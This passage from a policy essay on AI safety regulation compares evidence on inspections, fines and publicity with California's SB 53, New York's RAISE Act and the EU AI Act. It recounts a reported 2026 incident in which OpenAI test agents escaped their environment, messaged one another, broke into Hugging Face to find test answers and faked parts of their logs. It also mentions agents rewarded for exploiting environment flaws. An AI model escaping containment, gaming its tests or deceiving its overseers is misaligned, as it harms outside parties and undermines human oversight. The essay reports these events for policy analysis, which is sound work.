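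The tests still have some value, because the optimistic provider will probably receive a poor licence, and losing millions of dollars might make it reconsider. But Singh and colleagues emphasise that their mechanism does not physically stop anyone from releasing a system. To keep a dangerous model off the market, the regulator would have to ban releases by providers whose results fell short. Release would then depend on the test results, as in an ordinary approval system, and the provider's belief would no longer matter much.

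### Trade secrets, scarce auditors and dependence

Developers have good reason to worry about showing outsiders their models. A leak could help a rival or a thief, and an auditor who works for several companies might pass one company's ideas to another. Companies already manage similar risks when they let financial auditors or potential buyers inspect their accounts. AI auditors could work on the developer's premises, using monitored computers, and publish only a summary.

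Newer software could let an auditor test a model without seeing it and without showing the developer the questions. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one such system, but only with small models that were not in commercial use. These arrangements weaken the trade-secrets objection to audits at the first two levels, but they don't eliminate it for the deeper access needed to detect hidden objectives or fraud.

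A shortage of auditors is harder to fix quickly. Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised safety evaluation organisations employed only a few hundred people full-time, including 21 to 50 at METR. They thought there were probably enough potential auditors to cover the lower levels, partly because academics could be trained and specialists brought in from other firms, but not enough for every developer to have the most demanding audits. If a law requires more audits than qualified people can carry out, developers will turn to unqualified auditors who approve them without proper checks.

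The auditors' dependence on developers is the closest parallel to the problem in Gujarat. Outside evaluations have mostly been voluntary, although Illinois has passed a law requiring audits. Developers can influence what evaluators see and publish, and an evaluator that is too critical may lose access to the next model. Paying the same fee whatever the result does not remove this pressure, because the evaluator still wants to be invited back.

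Brundage and his colleagues suggest several other sources of money, including a levy on the industry, a fund run by a regulator, and insurers, some of which already inspect their customers. They do not choose among these options because there is little evidence about which works best. They also propose a body to inspect the auditors, modelled on the one the United States created after the Enron scandal to inspect auditors of company accounts.

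A regulator could copy much of the Gujarat reform by assigning accredited auditors at random, paying them from a levy and having a second team repeat part of each audit. The accuracy bonus would be harder to copy, because two competent teams can honestly disagree about whether an AI model is dangerous, while two engineers measuring the same chimney should get similar readings. If their pay depended on agreement, auditors would have a reason to give the answer they expected from everyone else, which could be the industry's own optimistic estimate. A bonus would be safer for narrower questions with checkable answers, such as whether the developer ran its tests before the release date or reported all the results.

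## Inspections, fines and publicity

When a regulator acts against a breach, a firm may conclude that it is more likely to be caught than it had thought, that the hazard is worse than it had thought, or both. Economists call the effect of expected punishment deterrence. The effect of learning that the hazard is worse could be called correction, since it moves the firm's estimate of the risk closer to the truth.

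Either deterrence or correction could change the conduct of the invented developer with a b of 0.2, which refuses a $40 million safety practice. Deterrence works, but only for as long as the developer expects a $20 million penalty for refusing. Correction works if new evidence raises its b to 0.4, and the developer would then want the practice even if the legislature repealed the rule. Seat belt laws seem to have deterred many drivers without correcting them, since belt use dropped when states repealed the laws.

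### Random inspections in California

The effect of inspections is hard to measure because inspectors often visit a workplace just after an accident or a complaint, and injury rates usually fall after a sudden rise whether or not an inspector comes. Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection, which allowed researchers to avoid this problem.

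In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of the inspected firms with 409 that the regulator could have chosen but did not. Each comparison firm was in the same industry and region as an inspected one, and as close to it in size as possible. The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims rather than from the logs that firms keep for the regulator, because inspectors often tell firms to keep fuller logs, which can make injuries seem to rise after a visit.

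Injuries fell by 9.4 per cent at the inspected firms relative to the comparison firms, and the cost of claims fell by 26 per cent. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period studied. By 2006, 4.4 per cent of the inspected firms had gone out of business, against 5.6 per cent of the comparison firms, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers found no significant effect on employment, payroll or sales. The plausible range for sales ran from a fall of 8.4 per cent to a rise of 8.8 per cent, so the study could have missed a moderate loss.

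Federal inspections had a similar effect. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) studied a programme that allocated some inspections at random, and found that each one led to 9 per cent fewer serious injuries over the next five years.

Neither experiment can separate deterrence from correction. An inspector who finds an unguarded saw shows the employer a hazard, orders a repair and proves that inspectors do visit. In testimony to Congress that shares the 2012 paper's title, Levine (2012) lists several possible reasons for the improvement: firms may have fixed the violations, learned something from the inspector, or become more aware of safety. The lasting effect doesn't show which mechanism was responsible, because a guard stays on a saw whatever the owner thinks of it. The California study also left out consultation visits, in which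 an adviser looks for hazards without issuing fines. Comparing randomly assigned inspections with randomly assigned consultations would come closer to isolating correction.

The costs offer weak evidence that employers underestimated their risks. The average firm in the study had workers' compensation costs of about $25,000 a year, so a 26 per cent cut would save about $33,000 over five years. Levine adds indirect costs such as lost production, using an insurer's survey of executives, and estimates that each inspection saved employers and their insurers $98,000 to $197,000. If that is roughly right, many employers had been passing up precautions that would have paid for themselves, as the compliance condition predicts for a firm with a low b. But the researchers did not measure what the repairs cost, and an employer who had never thought about the saw would have behaved the same way.

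### Extra inspections in India

A larger increase in inspections had a much smaller effect in India. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with an environmental regulator to double how often it inspected a randomly chosen group of industrial plants. The regulator had to assign the extra visits at random within the group. Compliance rose only slightly.

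The explanation seems to be which plants the inspectors visited. When the regulator chose, it concentrated on plants it suspected of polluting heavily. Duflo and colleagues estimate that half the plants received less than one visit a year under this system, while those the regulator expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. The random visits found fewer extreme violators, so more of them went to plants with little pollution to clean up or little reason to fear penalties. In the economists' simulations, the regulator's targeted inspections cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

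Johnson and colleagues calculate that federal inspectors in the United States could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by going to the workplaces where a visit would help most, and nearly as many by going where they expected the most injuries. The American and Indian results both suggest that targeting helps, but they differ on whether a random inspection achieves much by itself.

One possible reason is that inspections are rarer in the United States. Federal and state inspectors visit fewer than 1 per cent of workplaces in a year, so an American employer may learn something new from a visit, whereas many Indian plants already knew their inspectors. Another possible reason is that injuries to workers cost the employer money, so the employer has a reason to fix the hazards an inspector points out. Most of a factory's smoke harms its neighbours, so a plant that learns its smoke is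 more dangerous than it thought still saves little by cleaning up. Correcting the underestimate may therefore be enough for an employer but not for a polluter, and a frontier developer whose model could harm millions of strangers is more like the polluter. In the compliance condition, raising b has little effect if the developer's liability (L) is small.

The Indian regulator did all this with poor information about how much each plant polluted, and Duflo and colleagues conclude that better monitoring would cut emissions. An AI regulator could easily do worse if it relied on developers' own estimates to decide where to look. Suppose two developers each have a model with a 2 per cent risk. The developer with a b of 1 reports 2 per cent, and the developer with a b of 0.2 reports 0.4 per cent. A regulator that inspects the developer reporting the highest risk will choose the one that estimated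 its risk correctly over the one that underestimated it.

### How one mill's fine affected the others

Inspections matter partly because they can lead to fines. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) examined the effect of fines on 217 large American pulp and paper mills, using water pollution records from 1988 to 1996. Nearly half the mills broke their limits at least once. State and federal regulators recorded 423 violations but imposed only 24 fines, which ranged from $500 to $600,000 and averaged $48,000.

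In the year after a fine, the chance of a violation fell by about two-thirds across all the mills under the same regulator. The other mills responded almost as strongly as the fined mill. In the second year, the reduction was about 27 per cent. Formal warnings and orders that carried no fine had no detectable effect. An extra inspection had some effect, but much less than an extra fine.

Whether there was a fine seems to have mattered more than its size. Shimshack and Ward estimate that a 1 per cent larger fine reduced the chance of a violation by about 0.11 per cent, so doubling a fine would cut violations by only a further 7 per cent or so. The estimate comes partly from comparing years with and without a fine, so it is a rough guide to the effect of much larger fines.

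There were only 24 fines, and regulators did not impose them at random. A state that fined a mill may also have been getting tougher in ways the economists could not measure. The drop in violations after a fine is less likely to be just the end of a bad spell, because violations clustered for no more than about three months and fines came on average more than five months after the offence. The mills also reported their own pollution, so they might have responded to fines by hiding violations. Shimshack and Ward checked this by comparing violations in the months after a fine with and without an inspector present, and found no significant difference.

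This study gives fairly good evidence of deterrence. Managers who hear about a neighbouring mill's fine learn something about the regulator but almost nothing about their own mill's wastewater, which staff already measure every month. If correction had been important, the fined mill should have improved much more than the others, because only its staff had the regulator's findings explained to them. The effect also faded quickly, which suggests deterrence. But Shimshack and Ward did not observe what managers believed. Their model assumes that managers know what their mill gains from polluting and revise only their estimate of the likely penalty.

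### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

Starting in 2009, the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sent a press release to local newspapers and trade magazines when the penalties from an inspection exceeded a cutoff, usually $40,000. Its director called this "regulation by shaming". OSHA did not announce the cutoff, so managers had little chance to keep their penalties just below it. A workplace with a $41,000 penalty was probably much like one with a $39,000 penalty, but was more likely to appear in the newspaper.

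*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used this cutoff to measure how publicity about one workplace affected others in the same industry nearby. Over the next three years, inspectors found 0.40 fewer violations per inspection at those neighbours when the original penalty was just above the cutoff than when it was just below. Officials did not follow the rule consistently, so crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. Dividing 0.40 by 0.24 gives the effect of a press release itself, about 1.7 fewer violations per inspection. The table gives Johnson's estimates for neighbours at different distances.

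| Neighbours within | Usual violations per inspection | Fall after a press release | Fall as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 2.3 | 1.68 | 73 per cent |
| 10 km | 2.3 | 0.84 | 37 per cent |
| 25 km | 2.2 | 0.81 | 37 per cent |
| 50 km | 2.2 | 0.66 | 30 per cent |

The estimates are imprecise, with a plausible range of about 0.4 to 2.9 fewer violations for neighbours within 5 km. A 2017 draft of the paper found no response at any distance among workplaces in other industries. It also found fewer inspections prompted by deaths or serious accidents among neighbours in the same industry.

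Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did, because a press release reaches many workplaces at once. Johnson told Safety+Health (*‘Regulation by Shaming’*, 2020) that the calculation assumed about 311 inspections of similar workplaces within 31 miles after a release. The 2017 draft counted only workplaces within 5 km and put the minimum at 40 extra inspections. It compared a press release's effect on neighbouring workplaces with an inspection's effect on the inspected workplace, and ignored any effect the inspection had on neighbours. OSHA has to inspect a workplace before it can publicise what it found there, so press releases add to the value of inspections but could not replace them.

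### Why the neighbours improved

Johnson went further than the other researchers in asking why firms responded. Violations of the safety standards named in the press releases fell by 0.22 per inspection, the same number as violations of all other standards. If managers had read the releases as a sign of what inspectors were looking for, or had learned from them about particular hazards such as missing guardrails, they should have improved most on the named standards. Those standards did improve more in proportion (25 per cent against 15 per cent) because they had fewer violations to begin with, but the figures are too imprecise for that gap to mean much.

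Unions made a much clearer difference. In areas where unions were relatively common, a press release led to about 1.8 fewer violations among neighbours within 10 km. Where they were less common, Johnson found no effect. The same contrast appeared between states without laws that weaken unions and states with them. Johnson concludes that employers feared how their workers would react to reading about violations, for example by demanding higher pay or leaving.

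This is a form of deterrence in which employees, rather than the government, impose the punishment. It is also evidence against the idea that publicity corrects managers' views of the danger, because a manager could learn about a hazard from the newspaper just as easily with or without a union. Workers may have revised their own views and pressed managers to act. But strongly unionised areas differ from others in many ways, some of which could explain the result.

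None of the California, India, paper industry or OSHA studies measured what managers believed about the danger. Enforcement could have made optimistic managers more realistic in any of these cases, perhaps most likely in the California inspections, but nobody has shown that it did.

### A handful of very rich developers

Small fines may have worked on paper mills because compliance was cheap. On average the mills released about a third of what their permits allowed, so staying within the limits probably took mostly maintenance and attention. The invented developer's practice costs far more, and SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million is less than an hour's revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year.

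Shimshack and Ward point out that, besides the financial loss, a fine may bring a firm bad publicity, a worse relationship with the regulator and harsher treatment next time. For a rich developer, a $1 million fine would matter mainly as a warning of harsher penalties, so the law would have to allow them.

An order to stop would qualify. The $10 billion company would lose more than $800 million in sales, and perhaps its lead over a rival, if a regulator took all its products off the market for a month. A developer that believes its model will be safe and very profitable expects to lose more from such an order than one with doubts. The four studies did not test stop orders separately, but regulators have relied on them elsewhere, including at Gujarat's factories and the Peach Bottom nuclear plant.

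The developer must also believe that the regulator would give the order. Officials may hesitate to respond to a thin test report by withdrawing a product that millions of people use, and a developer that foresees this will not take the threat seriously. Delaying the next release for two weeks while the developer repeats the test would be easier to justify, and could still cost the developer far more than $1 million.

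Fining one company can deter others even in a small industry. The 217 mills came under 23 regulators, so a typical fine could influence only about eight other mills, perhaps not many more than the number of other frontier developers. But a small industry might see too few fines. The regulators imposed about one for every 80 years of a mill's operation. At that rate, a group of five developers would see a fine once every 16 years, and a fine's effect on other mills had more than halved by the second year. An optimistic developer might also learn little from a rival's fine if it concluded that the rival had been careless. With so few developers, though, a regulator could inspect every one of them each year and rely less on deterrence by example.

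**Publicity.** An AI developer's own staff may be best placed to punish it after bad publicity. Few of them belong to unions, but skilled engineers can often move to a rival, which gives them bargaining power. They may also own shares in the company or share its managers' optimism, in which case a report that it skipped a test would not bother them much. Publicity also depends on news coverage. According to the American Economic Association's summary of Johnson's study, struggling local newspapers could make press releases less effective. AI companies get plenty of coverage, but one more critical story may have little effect on a company that the press criticises every week.

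An inspector could try to correct a developer's estimate of its model's risks, for example by showing managers a transcript in which the model gives dangerous help that the company's own tests had missed. The transcript would be harder to dismiss than a fine, which a confident developer can blame on an overzealous official. The correction might not last, because the developer could decide that the problem was fixed in its next model.

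Penalties for poor records might also improve a firm's knowledge of its own risks. Levine told Congress that after OSHA fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping in the late 1980s, the injury rates reported by very large manufacturing plants more than doubled. The increase presumably came mostly from better reporting. Similar penalties could make AI developers log every failure of their safeguards. Their safety records would look worse at first, but managers who had to read those logs would find it harder to keep believing that failures almost never happened.

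## The record of AI safety laws so far

In August 2025, the European Union became the first to turn frontier developers' voluntary safety practices into legal duties. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. None has been in force long enough to be studied the way seat belts and factory inspections have been, and there may be too few developers for such a study ever to be done. But there has already been one serious incident, in July 2026, when AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

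### What the laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and its main duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These larger companies must write, publish and follow a framework describing how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what they do to prevent one. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. With each new model, the companies must publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of the risks from using their models internally.

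Hardly any of these requirements limit what a developer may conclude about its models' risks. According to an analysis for the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the bill set no particular standards and only required developers to explain their approach. A developer that thinks its models are harmless can set a high threshold for extra safeguards, judge that each model falls below it, and still comply fully.

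The duty to follow the framework constrains an optimistic developer more. Suppose the developer has promised in its framework to stop work on any model that passes a certain hacking test. If a model passes, the developer must stop, even if its executives have since decided that the test was too easy. The developer could amend the framework instead, but SB 53 would then require it to publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

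SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that sincerely underestimates its systems' risks acts in good faith, but its statements may still be unreasonable, in which case California could in principle penalise it.

Earlier versions of the bill were tougher. Legislators cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and made the summaries about internal use confidential, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. One draft would also have required annual outside audits from 2030, as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted.

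New York's RAISE Act is now nearly a copy of California's SB 53. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amendments cut the fines by 90% (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). Companies that only build on other firms' models are exempt (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 goes further than SB 53 on verification by requiring annual independent audits from 2028.

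The EU's AI Act covers more models than California's law because it presumes a serious risk at a tenth of California's computing-power threshold. One way for developers to comply is to follow a Code of Practice, which requires them to write their own safety framework. Signing the code is optional, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in another way that it meets the Act's requirements.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act (European Union) |
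|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties in August 2025, enforcement on 2 August 2026 |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a framework; report on each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days | Much the same, but with incident reports within 72 hours | Evaluate models; reduce severe risks; protect models from theft; report serious incidents |
| Left to the developer | Thresholds, tests and safeguards | Thresholds, tests and safeguards | Many of the same choices, subject to review by the European Commission |
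| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more |

The EU's maximum fine for a developer with a turnover of $50 billion is $1.5 billion. A fine of that size was enough to sway the developer with a b of 0.2 in the worked example, while SB 53's $1 million was not. The Commission can also demand documents, test a model and order the developer to withdraw it. But before it can fine a developer for an overly optimistic assessment, it has to show that the assessment fell short of the Act's requirements, and experts still disagree about what a good assessment looks like.

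### What OpenAI expected

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous abilities into two levels, "High" and "Critical". A model with Critical hacking ability could, for example, plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI says it will halt further development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, rated the company's new models High for hacking but not Critical. To rule out Critical, OpenAI gave the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, a lot of computing power and had it attack widely used, well-defended software. Sol found promising weaknesses but could not turn any of them into a complete, working attack of the most serious kind. The UK AI Security Institute also tested Sol, which completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 7 of 10 attempts,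 compared with 2 of 10 for its predecessor. The simulated network was simpler than a real company's.

The system card also reported that GPT-5.6 was more likely than its predecessor to do things users had not asked for, though it still did so rarely. When OpenAI published the card, its models were already attacking Hugging Face. The dates below come from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, which all draw on OpenAI's own report.

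| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees AI agents reaching the internet without permission and leaving messages for one another |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff decide that the test need not stop |
| 8 July | The main attack begins |
| 9 July | OpenAI dates its system card for GPT-5.6 |
| 11 to 13 July | The attack reaches its height |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
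| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 to 20 July | After an internal alert, OpenAI finds that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces this publicly |

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards reduced. The models were supposed to attack practice targets in a closed environment, but they found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but an unreleased research model did most of the hacking.

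The system card did not cover the research model that led the attack. SB 53 requires a public report only when a developer makes a model available to others, so OpenAI had no duty to publish an assessment of this one. If OpenAI assessed the risks of its own use of the model, it had to send the state a summary, which would have been confidential.

OpenAI seems to have underestimated the chance that its models would escape their test environment, which it described as "highly isolated" even in its first account of the incident (OpenAI, 2026). The tests continued after staff saw signs of trouble in May and June, which resembles how people judged near misses in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments. The agents had escaped and nothing terrible had followed, so the escape may have come to seem tolerable. But nobody has published what those employees thought, and the June alert could have looked minor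 among many others. OpenAI later accepted that some of the early signs could have led it to respond sooner.

OpenAI's High rating for GPT-5.6 Sol may have been right, because Sol was not the main attacker. The company gave the same rating to the version it released in August and kept the same safeguards, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*. The system card's hacking assessment mostly covered what customers might do with a model behind several layers of protection. The harm came from OpenAI's own test, which ran with some of those protections switched off. A developer can estimate one danger accurately and barely consider another, in which case a single value of b for the whole company would be misleading.

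### Why SB 53 did not cover the intrusion

At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services told state legislators that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The office later said the law was not meant to require a report of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophe as the law defines it. Nobody is known to have been hurt at Hugging Face, and there is no sign that the damage approached $1 billion.

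The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to produce it and shows that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased. This provision might have applied to the incident. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigated and found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. The test was designed to measure hacking, not deception, so the remaining question is whether the risk of a catastrophe had materially increased. The developer has to answer that question first, when deciding whether to file a report, and an optimistic developer would probably answer no.

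A duty to report the July attack would have made little difference to the timing, since SB 53 allows 15 days and OpenAI announced its role within about a day of finding the evidence. A duty to report the escapes in late May would have mattered more. If the law had required a report whenever a model under test reached the internet without permission, OpenAI's would have been due by mid-June, several weeks before the attack. Such a rule would require little judgment from the developer, because staff can usually tell from network records whether a model reached the internet. But it might produce many reports of harmless events, and an official reading OpenAI's report in June could have reached the same conclusion as the company's on-call staff.

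Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. It would have required annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 after members of Congress and technology leaders dismissed the dangers as hypothetical or science fiction. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and has since called for strengthening SB 53. Wiener is not a neutral judge of his own bill, and nobody knows whether an annual audit would have found the weakness in OpenAI's test environment, though it would have given someone outside the company a reason to look.

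The EU's Code of Practice has a lower threshold for reporting. It asks signatories, which include OpenAI, to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving one of their models within five days of learning about it. It is less clear how the EU's rules apply to a research model that OpenAI never put on the market. The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on 2 August, less than two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, and sent its first requests for information that month. It can fine a company for answering these requests incompletely or misleadingly, as well as for breaking the underlying rules.

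*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, defends SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later laws. California trusts companies to design their own safety practices, and public bodies then check their claims. The report also concludes that the state needs to get better at evaluating AI systems and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. In July, the state relied mainly on OpenAI to learn what had happened.

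### California's lawsuit

State attorneys general began questioning OpenAI within weeks. Alabama's sent the company a subpoena in August, and a coalition of states demanded answers about its testing, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation that month and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November.

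The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* bases its two main claims on laws that long predate modern AI, rather than on SB 53. One is the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The other allows the state to act against a public nuisance, meaning something that endangers or disturbs many people.

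Bonta wants a court to order changes in how OpenAI tests its models and to make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He also asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The total depends on what counts as a violation. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though few of those incidents may have harmed anyone outside the company. If a court counted 80 incidents as violations by each of the two named OpenAI companies, the penalties would come to $400,000. Counting each of the roughly 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack instead would bring the total to $3.5 million, and counting every customer who read a misleading statement could raise it far more.

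A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than the money. Like a prescriptive rule, it would apply whatever the company thought of the risk. But a lawsuit of this kind usually comes after something has gone wrong, so a developer who underestimates the chance of an accident also underestimates the chance of being sued.

### Knowledge and optimism

Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. If he is right, OpenAI estimated the danger reasonably well and accepted it, perhaps because safer testing would have slowed the company down and other people would bear most of the harm. Heavier penalties for accidents would then affect OpenAI more than a company that underestimates its risks.

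A company can know that its models are dangerous and still be optimistic about containing them. OpenAI knew that its models could hack, since it was testing how well they did it, but it may not have believed that they could escape. The complaint allows for this possibility by alleging that OpenAI "ignored or missed" the warning signs. Ignoring them would suggest disregard, but OpenAI could have missed them through optimism or simple inattention.

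The best evidence would be OpenAI's internal messages from late May and 27 June. Bonta says OpenAI has answered his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. METR and Redwood Research had access to internal material, but at OpenAI's request they covered only 26 June to 13 July and did not examine how well the company's safeguards worked or how it responded. OpenAI's training may also have contributed, since the company later found that it had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting flaws in their environment. Its earlier estimate may well have left out this danger.

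California may be able to win part of its case without proving what OpenAI knew. Under the Unfair Competition Law, courts generally ask whether a statement was likely to deceive the public, even if the company believed it was true. An optimistic developer that promises secure testing could therefore be liable if its testing is insecure.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI takes the problem seriously and has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address it, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He also pointed to OpenAI's published technical reports and strengthened safeguards, the Associated Press reported in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled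 on the allegations.

Anthropic and Meta have reported that their models broke into real systems during tests. These reports may not help OpenAI in court, but they suggest that several developers were overconfident about their test environments at the same time. Boeing and its regulator made a similar mistake with the 737 MAX when they assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. If a law had required developers to meet the industry's usual standard for containing models under test, OpenAI might have complied and the attack might still have happened.

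### What developers publish

The laws have changed what the largest developers publish less than one might expect. When California's legislators passed SB 53, they noted that the major companies already published safety frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them reported enough. The law requires a report on each new model, but a system card can meet that requirement, and OpenAI had been publishing system cards for years. The card for GPT-5.6 goes well beyond the legal minimum, with detailed test results and evaluations by several outside organisations. Its definition of Critical comes from a version of the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI published in April 2025, five months before the governor signed SB 53.

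SB 53 therefore probably did not change what OpenAI disclosed in the card. It could still prevent OpenAI from disclosing less in future, and it may have more effect on developers that used to disclose little.

Outsiders cannot see the duties that look most likely to bind developers. SB 53 created a duty to send the state summaries of internal risk assessments, but those summaries are confidential. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers or violations. That may be important, because catching a developer that breaks its own framework would depend almost entirely on an insider speaking up, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. At the August hearing, seven months after the law took effect, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53, which suggests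 the public had little chance of knowing.

### Disputes over following the framework

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated High for hacking. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires extra protections for models with that rating, including some against a model deceiving the company during heavy internal use. Critics complained that OpenAI had left out the protections against deception. According to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, OpenAI answered that these applied only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability.

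A second dispute followed the Hugging Face attack. Several AI safety advocates told Nolan that the models had apparently reached Critical, in which case OpenAI should have halted development. The models had worked for days without human help and devised their own way in, which fits part of the definition. But another part mentions attacks "of all severity levels", and the founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that thought the models had reached Critical, conceded that the wording was open to interpretation. OpenAI did not say whether it thought the models were Critical, but it deactivated the research model and restricted access to it.

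Although Nolan describes the Preparedness Framework as a voluntary commitment, SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes under the law. But OpenAI wrote the ambiguous sentences and was the first to interpret them. A developer that thinks a model is safe will prefer the reading that lets it continue, and California could fine it at most $1 million per violation for a wrong reading.

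The clearest case of a framework restraining OpenAI came in early August. The company slowed development of its next model after finding that the model's hacking ability had reached the Critical threshold, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. SB 53 may have contributed, since breaking the framework could have meant breaking the law. But the same law was in force in February, when OpenAI read its framework much more narrowly. The new model was more capable, and by August OpenAI had also seen its models attack another company. The attack seems a more likely reason for the stricter approach than SB 53.

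A few weeks after the attack, OpenAI also split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks. Senior staff in other teams took over the work, with separate people responsible for biology and hacking. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it ensures it follows its framework, but lets it organise the work as it likes.

### Anthropic's pause commitments

In February 2026, Anthropic revised its safety policy to remove its commitments to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards were not good enough. SB 53 does not stop a developer from weakening its promises. The developer must publish an explanation when it materially changes the framework covered by the law, but no official has to approve the change.

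Anthropic dropped its commitments less than two months after SB 53 made published frameworks enforceable. The law may have contributed to that decision, since the Transportation Research Board warned that firms may write less ambitious plans when regulators can punish them for falling short. But a $1 million fine is a weak reason to abandon a major promise, and competition is a simpler explanation. A developer that pauses alone would lose market share to rivals that carry on, and that loss would matter to Anthropic whether or not a law required it to keep its word.

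Lawsuits could discourage ambitious promises more than SB 53 does. Before the law passed, Transformer suggested that published safety policies might help courts decide what counts as reasonable care. California's complaint uses OpenAI's policies in a similar way, alleging that the company failed to follow them and misled the public about its safeguards. A developer reading the complaint could respond by testing more carefully or by promising less.

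### Changes after the intrusion

OpenAI made its most burdensome known changes of 2026 after incidents, and it made some of them before any regulator could have ordered them. On 21 July, it announced that it was imposing strict controls on its test infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity". At that point, Bonta had not yet opened his formal investigation, and the Commission's enforcement powers had not begun.

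The compliance condition may explain why a company would do this without an order. Tighter controls would have slowed OpenAI's research in June too, but the company apparently did not think they were worth it then. The attack may have led it to correct its estimate of the risk, and so of the losses the controls would prevent. OpenAI could also foresee investigations, lawsuits and worried customers, so deterrence probably played some part from the beginning.

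Axios reported that by late August, OpenAI was still pausing some of its work and had delayed the release of its next model, Astra, while it reviewed its safety practices. From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. OpenAI explained in its November 2026 post *Managing frontier AI risk* that it did so because another research model had gained limited access to the internet, two months after the company tightened its controls. None of the four laws sets a fixed rule that would have required such a pause. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without any live internet connection.
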